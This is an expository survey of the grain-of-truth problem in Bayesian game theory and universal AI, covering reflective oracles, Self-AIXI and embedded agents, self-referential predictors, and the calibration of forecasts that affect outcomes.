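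*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's moves, and has beliefs about the others' strategies. It updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and always plays a best reply to them, discounting later payoffs. If the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, they eventually predict each other accurately. Since each plays a best reply to accurate predictions, their play also becomes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs or assume the others are rational.

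One of their examples is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a list of strategies. All but one cooperate until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The other has no set round and cooperates for as long as the opponent does. A player who is sure the opponent will defect from round 50 does best to defect from round 49, which is another strategy on the list. For any prior over these strategies, a player's best reply is also on the list. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

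Leike and colleagues point out that if tit for tat is added to this list, the list no longer contains every strategy a player may want to use. A player who suspects that the opponent is playing tit for tat may want to test this by cooperating again after a run of defections, which no strategy on the list, including tit for tat, would do.

In repeated Matching Pennies, two Bayesian players can both have a grain of truth only if at least one of them randomizes. Neither can expect to gain by randomizing, because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply. But if both were deterministic, each would eventually become nearly certain of the other's next move and choose its own move to win, which is impossible because only one player can win each round.

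### Why the condition is hard to meet

The economist John Nachbar proved in 1997 that several reasonable requirements on a class of strategies conflict. His result applies to games like Matching Pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and a player gains from knowing the opponent's move in advance. As Wyeth and colleagues state it, no class of strategies meets all of these conditions:

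- Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- The class is closed under simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomized strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomized one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the class.

The conflict comes from the diagonal argument. Suppose the matcher has a nearly best reply to its beliefs. Some deterministic strategy in the class makes only moves that this reply makes fairly often, so that strategy is nearly best too. Suppose the matcher plays it. Because the class is closed under simple changes, it also contains a mismatcher that works out the matcher's move and plays the opposite, so the matcher loses every round. If the matcher had learned to predict this mismatcher, a nearly best reply would win almost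 every round, so it cannot have learned to do so.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found a related obstacle when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose that, before a repeated game of Matching Pennies begins, each payoff shifts by a small amount drawn from a continuous range. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected value given its beliefs. After such a shift, the probability of an exact tie is zero. The players therefore act deterministically and, by the argument about two deterministic players, either they fail to predict each other or at least one isn't playing rationally.

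Foster and Young show that this failure occurs under any learning rule. A player trying to predict its opponent's next move must also make a move that the opponent can see. The opponent may respond by changing its behavior, which makes the prediction wrong. As a result, the predicted probabilities continue to differ substantially from the true ones in a positive fraction of rounds.

This is compatible with Harsanyi's purification, in which small private variations in payoffs make deterministic players look random. Those variations are new each time the players play, so past moves don't reveal the next one. In Foster and Young's setting, the payoffs shift once and then stay fixed.

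### A class that contains its own learners

Leike and colleagues solved the problem with reflective oracles. Their class of hypotheses consists of all programs that can call one such oracle and that, given the history so far, return the next event at random. The class includes every ordinary computable strategy, because a program need not call the oracle.

The first difficulty is making the list, because no program can list exactly the programs that always halt. The list therefore has to include some that may run forever. But the oracle divides any probability missing from such a program's forecast between heads and tails, so every program on the list yields a complete forecast.

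The mixture must also belong to the class. It does, because a program can use oracle calls to estimate any other program's output probabilities, and so can average the forecasts of the whole list to any desired accuracy.

Finally, the agent that acts on the mixture has to belong to the class. It estimates the value of each action by looking far enough ahead that later rewards hardly matter. It then compares the actions with a single oracle call, which also settles ties, as in the previous section. If it instead kept refining its estimates until one action was clearly better, it would never act when two actions were exactly equal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that the class contains every Bayes-optimal agent of this kind, and any modification of one that a program with the oracle can compute. A world can therefore contain several such agents and still be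 one of the hypotheses each of them considers.

Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing construction. They build a strategy ζ that belongs to the class. For each strategy in the class, ζ gives every course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it. The program for ζ calculates each forecast from its earlier ones, which it gets by querying the oracle about its own source code. If each player uses ζ as its belief about every opponent and plays a best reply computed with the oracle, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to any computable repeated game. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up playing heads about half the time.

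The class avoids Nachbar's result because some of its randomized strategies have no deterministic counterpart in the class, meaning a deterministic strategy that sticks to moves the randomized one might make. Consider a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle which move program number t on the list is more likely to make, and then makes the other move. It differs from every deterministic program in at least one round, so none of them can be its counterpart. The strategy is itself on the list, and when it reaches its own number, it does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, just like `liar`, so the oracle has to answer with a fair coin flip. With a deterministic oracle, this strategy could not be on the list.

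Wyeth and colleagues give two answers to Foster and Young. First, their class is countable, so it cannot include payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. Second, the oracle can create the exact ties that seemed infinitely unlikely. The mixture includes programs that may never halt, and the oracle can divide their missing probability in a way that shifts the players' beliefs just enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

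Both results can therefore be true. A payoff drawn from a continuous range is almost certainly a number that no program can compute, even with the oracle, so Foster and Young's obstacle still applies to players with such payoffs. Players with computable payoffs can converge, but only because the oracle sets their beliefs so precisely that they are indifferent.

### Learning an unknown game

Kalai and Lehrer assume that players know their own payoffs. A Bayesian agent that doesn't know the game may never learn to play it well, even if its prior contains a grain of truth.

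Suppose a safe job pays 50 cents a day forever. A second job pays either a dollar a day or nothing, and an agent that takes it can never leave. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the second job paying a dollar, it values that job at 40 cents a day and stays in the safe one. It learns nothing about the second job by staying, so if that job does pay a dollar, the agent loses half its possible income forever, even though it gave the truth a probability of 0.4.

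Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling to make agents explore. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while before picking again. At each pick, it has a 40% chance of taking the second job, so it will eventually take it. If the job pays nothing, the agent is stuck. The convergence theorem still holds, because it only compares the agent with the best it could do from where it is now, and an agent stuck in an unpaid job has no better option.

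If every player uses Thompson sampling over the oracle class, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1. This holds even if the players don't know the game or that there are other players, and even in one endless game that never repeats. The randomness in Thompson sampling provides the exploration that the proof needs. Exploration doesn't always require randomness, since an agent could find out about the second job by planning to try it on day 100, but the tie-breaking in Matching Pennies does.

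Since some reflective oracles can be approximated in the limit, these Thompson-sampling strategies can be too. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that one fixed set of such strategies converges to an approximate equilibrium in every computable game. As with the oracle itself, nobody can tell how close an approximation is at a given time, so this is not a method for playing within a deadline. *Attacking the grain of truth problem* calls the result significant progress but notes that Thompson sampling sacrifices many planning horizons before it converges.

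Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all the players share an oracle. They speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of the same culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for an agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings.

### An agent that learns its own policy

The Bayesian agents described so far are uncertain about the world but plan their own future actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture over environments and a self-model, which is a mixture over policies (rules for choosing actions). For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the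 highest estimate and then updates the self-model on that action.

The agent estimates that each choice it makes is at least as good as what its self-model predicted. As the self-model learns to predict these improvements, the agent also includes them in its estimates for later choices. Catt and colleagues compared approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI, and the Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two.

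Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions, one of which is that its self-model considers its actual policy. They suggest adding that policy to the list, but leave the full study of such policy classes to future work. Adding it changes the mixture and so can change the policy, which is the same loop that the two players faced. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle. They prove that the class of oracle-computable policies contains a Self-AIXI policy for its own mixture. That policy is randomized because the agent again uses the oracle to choose between tied actions.

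The other assumption concerns actions that the agent never takes. Suppose that every Monday it can spend a dollar or invest it, and on Tuesday it can collect 3 dollars from an investment or forget to. If the self-model assigns only a 20% chance to collecting, investing seems worth 60 cents, so the agent spends the dollar. If it did invest, it would collect, because on Tuesday collecting would clearly be its best action. But it never invests, so it never sees itself collect, and the self-model may never improve.

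Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible behavior isn't much larger after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. They conjecture that this holds except in unusual cases. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition slightly unnatural and say nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. Random exploration would help in the example, because an agent that sometimes invested by chance would discover that it collects. Self-AIXI doesn't explore this way, because it always takes an action that currently looks best.

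### One mixture for the agent and the world

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the environment, so what it learns about one doesn't affect the other. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* use a single mixture over "universes". Each universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to its observations and rewards. The mixture's prediction of the next action is the self-model, and its prediction of what follows a given action is the environment model.

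Such an agent updates its beliefs twice per round. After it acts, it multiplies each universe's weight by the probability that universe assigned to the action, then rescales the weights. After it observes the result, it does the same for the observation. Its own action can therefore be evidence about other agents that may resemble it.

In Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either takes 1 dollar or gives the other player 3. Suppose the agent considers two universes equally likely. The agent and its twin each cooperate independently, with probability 0.9 in the first universe and 0.1 in the second. If the agent cooperates, the probability it assigns to the first universe rises to 0.9, and the probability that the twin cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, the probability that the twin cooperates becomes 0.18. Cooperating is worth 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 dollars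 and defecting 1 + 3 × 0.18 = 1.54 dollars, so the agent cooperates.

Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. A causal agent would not treat its own choice as evidence about the twin. It would assign a probability of 0.5 to the twin cooperating, whatever it chose itself, and would defect because defecting is worth $2.50 and cooperating only $1.50.

The agent's reason to cooperate depends on its uncertainty about itself. Suppose both players cooperate in the first round. The odds in favor of the first universe are now 81 to 1, so the agent will learn little from its next move. If it looks only one round ahead, cooperating is worth about 2.70 dollars and defecting 3.46, so it defects. Yet the first universe gave it a probability of only 0.1 of defecting, and the second gave each player a probability of only 0.1 of cooperating in the first round. Neither universe describes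 an agent that cooperates first and then defects because of what it has learned, so the prior has no grain of truth and its forecasts aren't guaranteed to converge.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that if the grain-of-truth condition holds, the agents' forecasts converge to the truth and their play converges to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how similar it is to other agents. These beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are best responses given the agents' true similarities, and the agents converge toward one only under further conditions. In either kind of equilibrium, twins can cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

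The agent also needs what the paper calls a grain of uncertainty, which means that its mixture gives every possible history and action a positive probability. If the self-model gave an action probability zero, forecasting what follows that action would involve dividing by zero, and the agent couldn't compare the action with the others. One hypothesis in which everything happens at random, including the agent's own actions, is enough to make all these probabilities positive. The agent must consider it possible that it acts at random, even if it doesn't. Its forecast for an action it almost never takes is then well defined but may be unreliable, because it comes mostly from hypotheses in which the agent behaves differently from usual.

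The paper extends the reflective-oracle construction to universes so that a class including all computable universes meets the grain-of-truth condition. It also proves that an alternative exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. An ordinary mixture over computable universes would not be enough. The paper cites work by Wyeth and Hutter on an agent that uses such a mixture. The agent's own behavior falls outside its hypotheses, and it fails to learn from some sequences of actions and observations.

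### A predictor among its own hypotheses

Kusum studies the same kind of closure for a predictor that forecasts the next bit of a sequence but takes no actions. The predictor ξ combines all the programs that use a given reflective oracle, giving weight 2⁻ᴷ to a hypothesis whose shortest description is K bits long, and ξ itself belongs to the class it predicts.

A hypothesis may therefore use the predictor's own forecasts. For example, it could copy every forecast except those above 0.9, which it lowers to 0.9. Kusum proves that the class also contains every hypothesis that a program can compute from the forecasts. The predictor's total loss exceeds that of such a hypothesis by at most K + C bits, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis from the forecasts and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. This bound holds on every sequence, even one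 that doesn't come from any hypothesis in the class.

This helps when only part of a sequence follows a rule. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor, the mixture on which AIXI is based, can fail to learn the rule. They choose the odd bits using the predictor's own forecasts, so that however long the sequence runs, it still sometimes gives the correct even bit a probability well below 1.

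Kusum's predictor can't fail in this way. We can compare it with a hypothesis that copies the predictor on odd bits and follows the rule on even bits. The two have equal losses on odd bits, and the hypothesis has no loss on even bits. The predictor's total loss on even bits is therefore at most K + C bits. If K + C is 100, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, and its probability for the correct even bit must approach 1. Lattimore and colleagues had already shown that a normalized version of the ordinary predictor, whose probabilities sum to 1, learns such rules when they determine the selected bits exactly. Kusum's result also covers rules that only give probabilities, but it leaves open whether the normalized ordinary predictor can learn these probabilistic rules.

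A partial rule may also give only a range, for example that the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8 after two zeros. The comparison hypothesis then copies the predictor whenever its forecast is in the range, and otherwise uses the nearest end of the range. Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast to the permitted range at step t. For any source that obeys the rule, Kusum proves that

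2 × E[d₁² + d₂² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where E is the expected value and K is now the length of the shortest description of the rule. With K + C = 100, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the range is at most about 3,466, over an infinite sequence. The forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1, even if no program could compute how the source behaves within it.

The forecasts are definite probabilities, but computing them requires an oracle that can randomize. A program that computes the same forecast twice may get two slightly different approximations, so Kusum's constructions store the first answer and reuse it. With a deterministic oracle, programs could compute the best mixture's forecasts only in the limit. The predictor would again fall outside its own class, and the hypotheses that copy it would no longer be available for comparison.

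Kusum also asks whether the forecasts contain enough information to reconstruct every hypothesis in the class. A modified predictor's forecasts do, because it stores the hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts for certain histories. To store a probability p, it forecasts (1 + p)/3, so multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers p. Each sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the change adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the predictor's total log loss. It is an open question whether the original predictor already contains this information.

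The same kind of comparison proves that the predictor is calibrated. Suppose it kept forecasting 0.65 but the event happened 80% of the time. A hypothesis that copied the predictor but forecast 0.8 in those cases would gain about 0.078 bits per forecast on average. If K + C is 100, this could continue for only about 1,280 forecasts before the gain exceeded the bound. Since a program can't always determine whether a forecast is exactly on the edge of a range, Kusum's test gives less weight to forecasts near the edges. If the total weight of the forecasts in a range grows without limit, the difference between their weighted average and the weighted frequency of the event approaches zero. This holds on every sequence, even one whose bits depend on the predictor's forecasts.

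## Can a forecaster be reliable when its forecasts change what happens?

Kusum's predictor stays calibrated even when its forecasts affect the sequence, but it relies on an oracle that no program can compute. How closely an ordinary program can match it depends on how strictly its forecasts are tested.

Suppose a forecaster announces every day the probability that it will rain tomorrow. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls such a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. To measure this over T days, let n(c) be the number of days with forecast c, and a(c) the fraction of those days on which it rained. The calibration score is the average gap between the two,

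sum over all forecasts c of (n(c)/T) × |a(c) − c|,

and a calibrated forecaster's score approaches zero as T grows.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being accurate. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a period with rain every day in the first half and none in the second. Forecasting 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is forecasting 100% in the first half and 0% in the second. But calibrated forecasts are useful to people who know nothing about the forecaster. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a traveler who lands in an unfamiliar city and wants a simple rule, such as carrying an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 70%. If the forecasts are calibrated, the same rule works in every city.

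### Rain that defies the forecast

Dawid proved that a Bayesian with consistent probabilities assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any prior would be calibrated on every possible sequence, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. Oakes lets the chance of rain depend on the forecast x. The chance is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x if x is higher, so a forecast of 30% gives rain an 80% chance and a forecast of 70% gives it a 30% chance. This function has no fixed point, so the frequency of rain never matches the forecast.

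Dawid replied in the same year with an even simpler adversary, which makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. This is the threshold rule again, with the weather in place of the agent's act. We can try this adversary on Laplace's rule, which forecasts (k + 1)/(n + 1) in round n if it has rained k times so far.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
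| Forecast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 1/2 | 5/11 |
| Rain | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

It never rained on the five days with a forecast of 1/2, which adds 5/10 × 1/2 = 0.25 to the score. The other five forecasts were each made once, and it rained each time. Their errors run from 0.67 down to 0.55 and add 0.29, for a total score of 0.54.

No deterministic forecaster can get its score below 1/2 against this adversary. If the forecast is below 1/2, it rains, so the forecast is off by more than 1/2. Otherwise it doesn't rain, so the forecast is off by at least 1/2. Keeping the forecasts secret doesn't help, because the adversary can run the forecaster's program.

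A Bayesian who treats the days as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias would use Laplace's rule. This Bayesian is certain of being calibrated, but is wrong because the prior has no grain of truth. The forecasts still look reasonable as a group, since they average 0.46 and it rained on half the days. The miscalibration appears only when we separate the forecasts of exactly 1/2 from those just below it.

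### Tossing a coin between neighboring forecasts

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proved that a forecaster who can randomize can make the gap between forecasts and frequencies as small as it likes on every sequence. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), the result had been available as a technical report since 1991, but journals kept rejecting it on the grounds that it "cannot be true."

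The theorem holds even against an adversary that knows the forecaster's program, all past forecasts and the probabilities with which the program will choose today's forecast. But the adversary must choose today's weather before it learns which forecast the program randomly selected.

Hart's proof starts with an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. The forecaster can then compute the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the score. Random variation also adds to the score, because the number of rainy days in n days typically differs from its expected value by up to √n/2. In the worst case, the T days are spread evenly over the N forecasts and this variation adds up to ½√(N/T), which is at most 1/(2N) once T reaches N³. With N = 10, a thousand days are enough for an expected score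 of at most 10%.

A real forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem still applies, because the game has finitely many days and forecasts. If the forecaster has a reply to each of the adversary's mixed strategies that keeps the expected score below a given level, then a single mixed strategy keeps it below that level against all of them. Hart notes that this looks like the fallacy of concluding that one woman is the mother of all children because every child has a mother. The inference is valid here because the players can randomize over finitely many strategies. The proof doesn't show how to construct the forecaster's strategy.

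Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives an explicit procedure for forecasting rain. The forecasts lie on the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, and the forecaster records the error of each forecast c, which is the past frequency of rain after that forecast, minus c. If some forecast has an error of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, the forecast 0 has been too low and the forecast 1 too high, so there must be two neighboring forecasts where the lower has been too low and the upper too high. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors.

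Suppose 0.4 has been too low by 0.1 and 0.5 has been too high by 0.3. The forecaster then announces 0.4 with probability 3/4 and 0.5 with probability 1/4. Let a be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The product e(c) × (a − c) is negative when today's miss offsets the past misses of the same forecast, and positive when it adds to them. Its expected value is

- with rain: 3/4 × 0.1 × 0.6 − 1/4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0075,
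- without rain: −3/4 × 0.1 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0075.

The weather makes no difference. The remaining 0.0075 comes from the 0.1 gap between the two forecasts, and a finer grid makes it smaller. Foster and Hart prove that the expected score eventually falls to 1/(2N) or less, which is 5% on this grid. They call the method "backcasting" because it only repairs the forecaster's record and doesn't predict the weather.

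If the adversary could see how the coin landed, it would make rain fall exactly when 0.4 came up, and the guarantee would fail. So the theorem covers events that respond to yesterday's forecast, but not events that respond to today's. This excludes the central case of self-prediction, in which an agent reads its own forecast and then acts on it. That agent has already seen how the coin landed, so randomizing won't make its forecasts calibrated unless it hides them from whatever part of it makes the decision.

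### Removing the coins

Dawid's adversary and the judgment that the forecaster has failed both depend on a sharp cutoff at 1/2. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) describes a forecaster who forecasts a 30.01% chance of rain on 200 days, 10 of which are rainy, and a 29.99% chance on another 100 days, 80 of which are rainy. The calibration score is terrible, but it rained on 90 of the 300 days, which is 30% and close to both forecasts.

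A smooth test pools nearby forecasts. As Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, define it, the smooth calibration error is the largest possible value of

f(p₁)(x₁ − p₁) + … + f(p_T)(x_T − p_T),

where pₜ is the forecast on day t and xₜ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The function f takes values between −1 and 1, and its slope is never steeper than 1, so it must give nearly equal weight to nearly equal forecasts. In the ten rounds above, the ordinary errors add up to 5.44, but no such f gets a total above 0.63.

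Sham Kakade and Dean Foster had proposed a similar test in 2004, called weak calibration, which a deterministic forecaster can pass. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) defines it by dividing each forecast's error between the neighboring grid points. On a grid with steps of 0.1, 30% of the error from a forecast of 0.47 counts toward 0.4 and 70% toward 0.5. These shares change gradually as the forecast moves, so an adversary has no sharp boundary to exploit.

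*Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, has the simplest argument that coins are unnecessary. It treats a test as a gambler who bets against the forecasts, which fail the test if the gambler gets rich. Each day, before hearing the forecast, the gambler declares a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p, and the stake must vary continuously with p. The gambler then wins S(p) × (x − p), where x is again 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. A negative stake is a bet against rain.

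The forecaster looks for a probability of rain p at which the gambler's stake is zero and announces it, so the gambler wins nothing. If there is no such p, the stake has the same sign everywhere, because it is continuous. The forecaster then announces 1 if the stake is always positive and 0 if it is always negative, and in either case the bet can't make money. The gambler's capital therefore never grows, whether or not it rains. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) accordingly describes the method as correcting past mistakes instead of foreseeing anything.

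How good the forecasts are depends on what the gambler checks. If it checks only whether they are right on average over all days, the forecaster can satisfy it by announcing 1 whenever there has been more rain than forecast so far and 0 whenever there has been less. Against Dawid's adversary, this forecaster would be certain and wrong every day but still right on average. A better gambler looks at the past misses of forecasts close to the day's forecast, p, and gives the closest ones the most weight. The forecaster then has to find a p around which the past misses cancel, which Vovk and colleagues did by halving an interval ten times. On a thousand random bits, their forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, but they fell fairly quickly when a thousand zeros followed.

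Against Dawid's adversary, the forecasts of such a method approach 1/2. Each forecast is still on the wrong side of 1/2, but nobody who measures the forecasts with limited precision can detect this.

Either random forecasts or a continuous test must blur the line between neighboring forecasts, and the two approaches are closely related. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* gets ordinary calibration from a deterministic smooth method by rounding each forecast at random to a nearby grid point. On the grid above, 0.47 would become 0.4 with probability 0.3 and 0.5 with probability 0.7. Vovk's *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) derives the randomized method from the continuous one by smoothing the gambler's stakes until they are continuous.

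### Forecasts that leak

An adversary can compute a deterministic forecaster's next forecast, so any guarantee that the forecaster has on every sequence must hold even if the forecast leaks before the event. Foster and Hart's 2018 paper proves that smooth calibration can be guaranteed despite such leaks. Their procedure is deterministic, uses a finite grid of forecasts and remembers only a fixed number of recent days. A forecaster facing only Dawid's adversary could be smoothly calibrated by alternating between 49.99% and 50.01%, because it would then rain every other day.

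Smooth calibration also covers the agent that reads its own forecast. Suppose the probability of an act is a continuous function r of the forecast. When the forecast is close to c, the act happens with a frequency close to r(c), and smooth calibration requires this frequency to be close to c. So nearly all the forecasts must be close to fixed points of r, where r(c) = c. For the person who does a chore with probability 0.9 − 0.6q when the forecast is q, the forecasts would eventually be near 0.5625, even if the forecaster doesn't know the formula and sees only whether the chore gets done. Grunberg and Modigliani had shown that a correct public forecast exists, and a smoothly calibrated forecaster can find one by repeated trial. But if there are several, as with the training plan, the forecaster may settle on a bad one.

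If the response jumps, as it does under the threshold rule, the forecasts may cluster around a value that is not a fixed point. They are right as a group, although each is wrong if taken exactly.

Whether this matters depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone who bets on rain at even odds whenever the forecast is at least 1/2, and against it otherwise, loses every bet against Dawid's adversary. Someone whose probability of betting on rain rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 45% to 55% will roughly break even. Foster and Hart (2021) argue that giving up sharp distinctions does little harm, because a decision-maker near the threshold is almost indifferent. That is true by the forecaster's probabilities, but the first bettor still loses every bet. To avoid this, the user has to respond gradually around the threshold, which may require randomizing, so the randomness moves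 from the forecaster to the user. For users who respond smoothly, *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) strengthens earlier guarantees that one set of forecasts can serve many people for whom mistakes have different consequences.

In Foster and Hart's 2021 paper, all the players in a game run the same deterministic program, which forecasts everybody's mixed strategy. Each player then responds with a nearly best reply that varies continuously with the forecast, which generally means mixing. The forecasts are close to the strategies the players use, and those strategies are nearly best replies to the forecasts, so the players are close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every round. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs. The shared program coordinates the players' expectations, as the shared oracle did for agents with reflective oracles, but unlike the oracle, it is computable.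 If the players instead use Foster and Vohra's randomized forecasts, only their long-run average behavior settles down, and it approaches a correlated equilibrium.

### How quickly the errors shrink

Researchers usually state the speed of calibration as a bound on the total error over T rounds, which is T times the score. Hart's proof gives a score of 1/N after N³ rounds, so the total error grows like T^(2/3). Nobody improved on the exponent of 2/3 for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues then proved that some smaller exponent is possible, without giving its value, and that no forecaster can guarantee an exponent below 0.54389.

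The proof models forecasting as a board game in which each cell represents a narrow range of forecasts, and a plus or minus in a cell represents an error that the forecaster hasn't yet corrected. One player points to an empty cell, and the other puts a sign in it and may erase minuses to its left and pluses to its right. For instance, if a forecast has been too low in the past, repeating it when the chance of rain is lower than the forecast brings its accumulated error back toward zero. The calibration error is smaller when fewer signs remain.

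*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives a better strategy for this game and the first explicit exponent, 0.662942288. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the total error from 10,000 to about 9,500. Both proofs use the minimax theorem, so they don't supply a practical procedure. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) presents a randomized forecaster that also achieves an exponent below 2/3, with a total running time of about $T^{3.5}$.

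Smooth tests allow smaller errors and simpler programs. In *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) measure the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Their deterministic forecaster keeps this distance to at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T rounds, or 201 over 10,000 rounds.

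The program is based on an imaginary forecaster that cheats by seeing each day's weather before announcing its forecast. Each day the program finds two neighboring grid points where the lower has so far been too low or exactly right, and the upper too high or exactly right. The cheat announces the upper point if it rains and the lower one if it doesn't. Each miss is therefore in the opposite direction from any past error at that point, so no point's total error ever exceeds 1. Over T rounds, with a grid of √T + 1 points, the cheat's errors add up to at most √T + 1. The real program can't see the weather first, so it announces either of the two points and then records the one the cheat would have chosen. Its forecast is never more than 1/√T away from the cheat's, which adds at most √T to the total error over T rounds. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022)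 uses a related idea, in which the forecaster avoids randomization by announcing an interval or two nearby values instead of a single number.

Ji and Gu have proved that the square root is the best possible rate, even for forecasters that randomize. Their proof needs something harder to forecast than fair coin tosses, because *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) had shown that a forecaster facing fair tosses can cancel its past errors by slightly biasing its later forecasts, and keep the total distance to a power of log T. Ji and Gu's adversary makes this correction cause new errors. If there has been more rain than forecast, the adversary raises the chance of rain above 1/2. To catch up, the forecaster has to announce something higher still, so its high forecasts turn out too high, and a smooth test can detect that. If the forecaster doesn't catch up and the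 gap reaches √T/3, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on, so the gap never closes. Every forecaster therefore has an expected smooth calibration error of at least 9√T/155, about 0.058√T. The bound also holds for a suitable sequence fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on the weather reacting to the forecasts.

### Forecasting more than two outcomes

When the only outcomes are rain and no rain, a forecaster can find the right forecast by searching for a change of sign. With more outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities, and the deterministic methods need a fixed point of the kind that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. Ordinary calibration also gets harder. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) proves that with d outcomes, no forecaster can guarantee a calibration score of ε in fewer than roughly d^(log 1/ε) days, even if it learns the true probabilities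 at the start of each day.

Hazan and Kakade showed that fast weak calibration would also give a fast way to find approximate Nash equilibria, a problem most researchers believe is hard. Their procedure uses a weakly calibrated program to forecast both players' moves in any two-player game. In each round, it computes a smoothed best reply for each player to the forecast of the other, draws a move from each reply, and reports the moves to the program as the outcome. After enough rounds, it picks one round at random. With probability above 1/2, the replies to a forecast near that round's forecast are an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the program's error were small after a total running time polynomial in the number of outcomes and the required precision 1/ε, randomized programs could solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. A deterministic self-predictor can be smoothly calibrated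 about a single yes-or-no act with little computation, but a comparably fast general method is therefore unlikely to exist when it must forecast a choice among many actions.

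## How can a deterministic agent be uncertain about its own next action?

The forecasters in the previous section could use only the record of past days. An agent with its own source code has more information, but it is logically uncertain about its next action until it has finished running that code.

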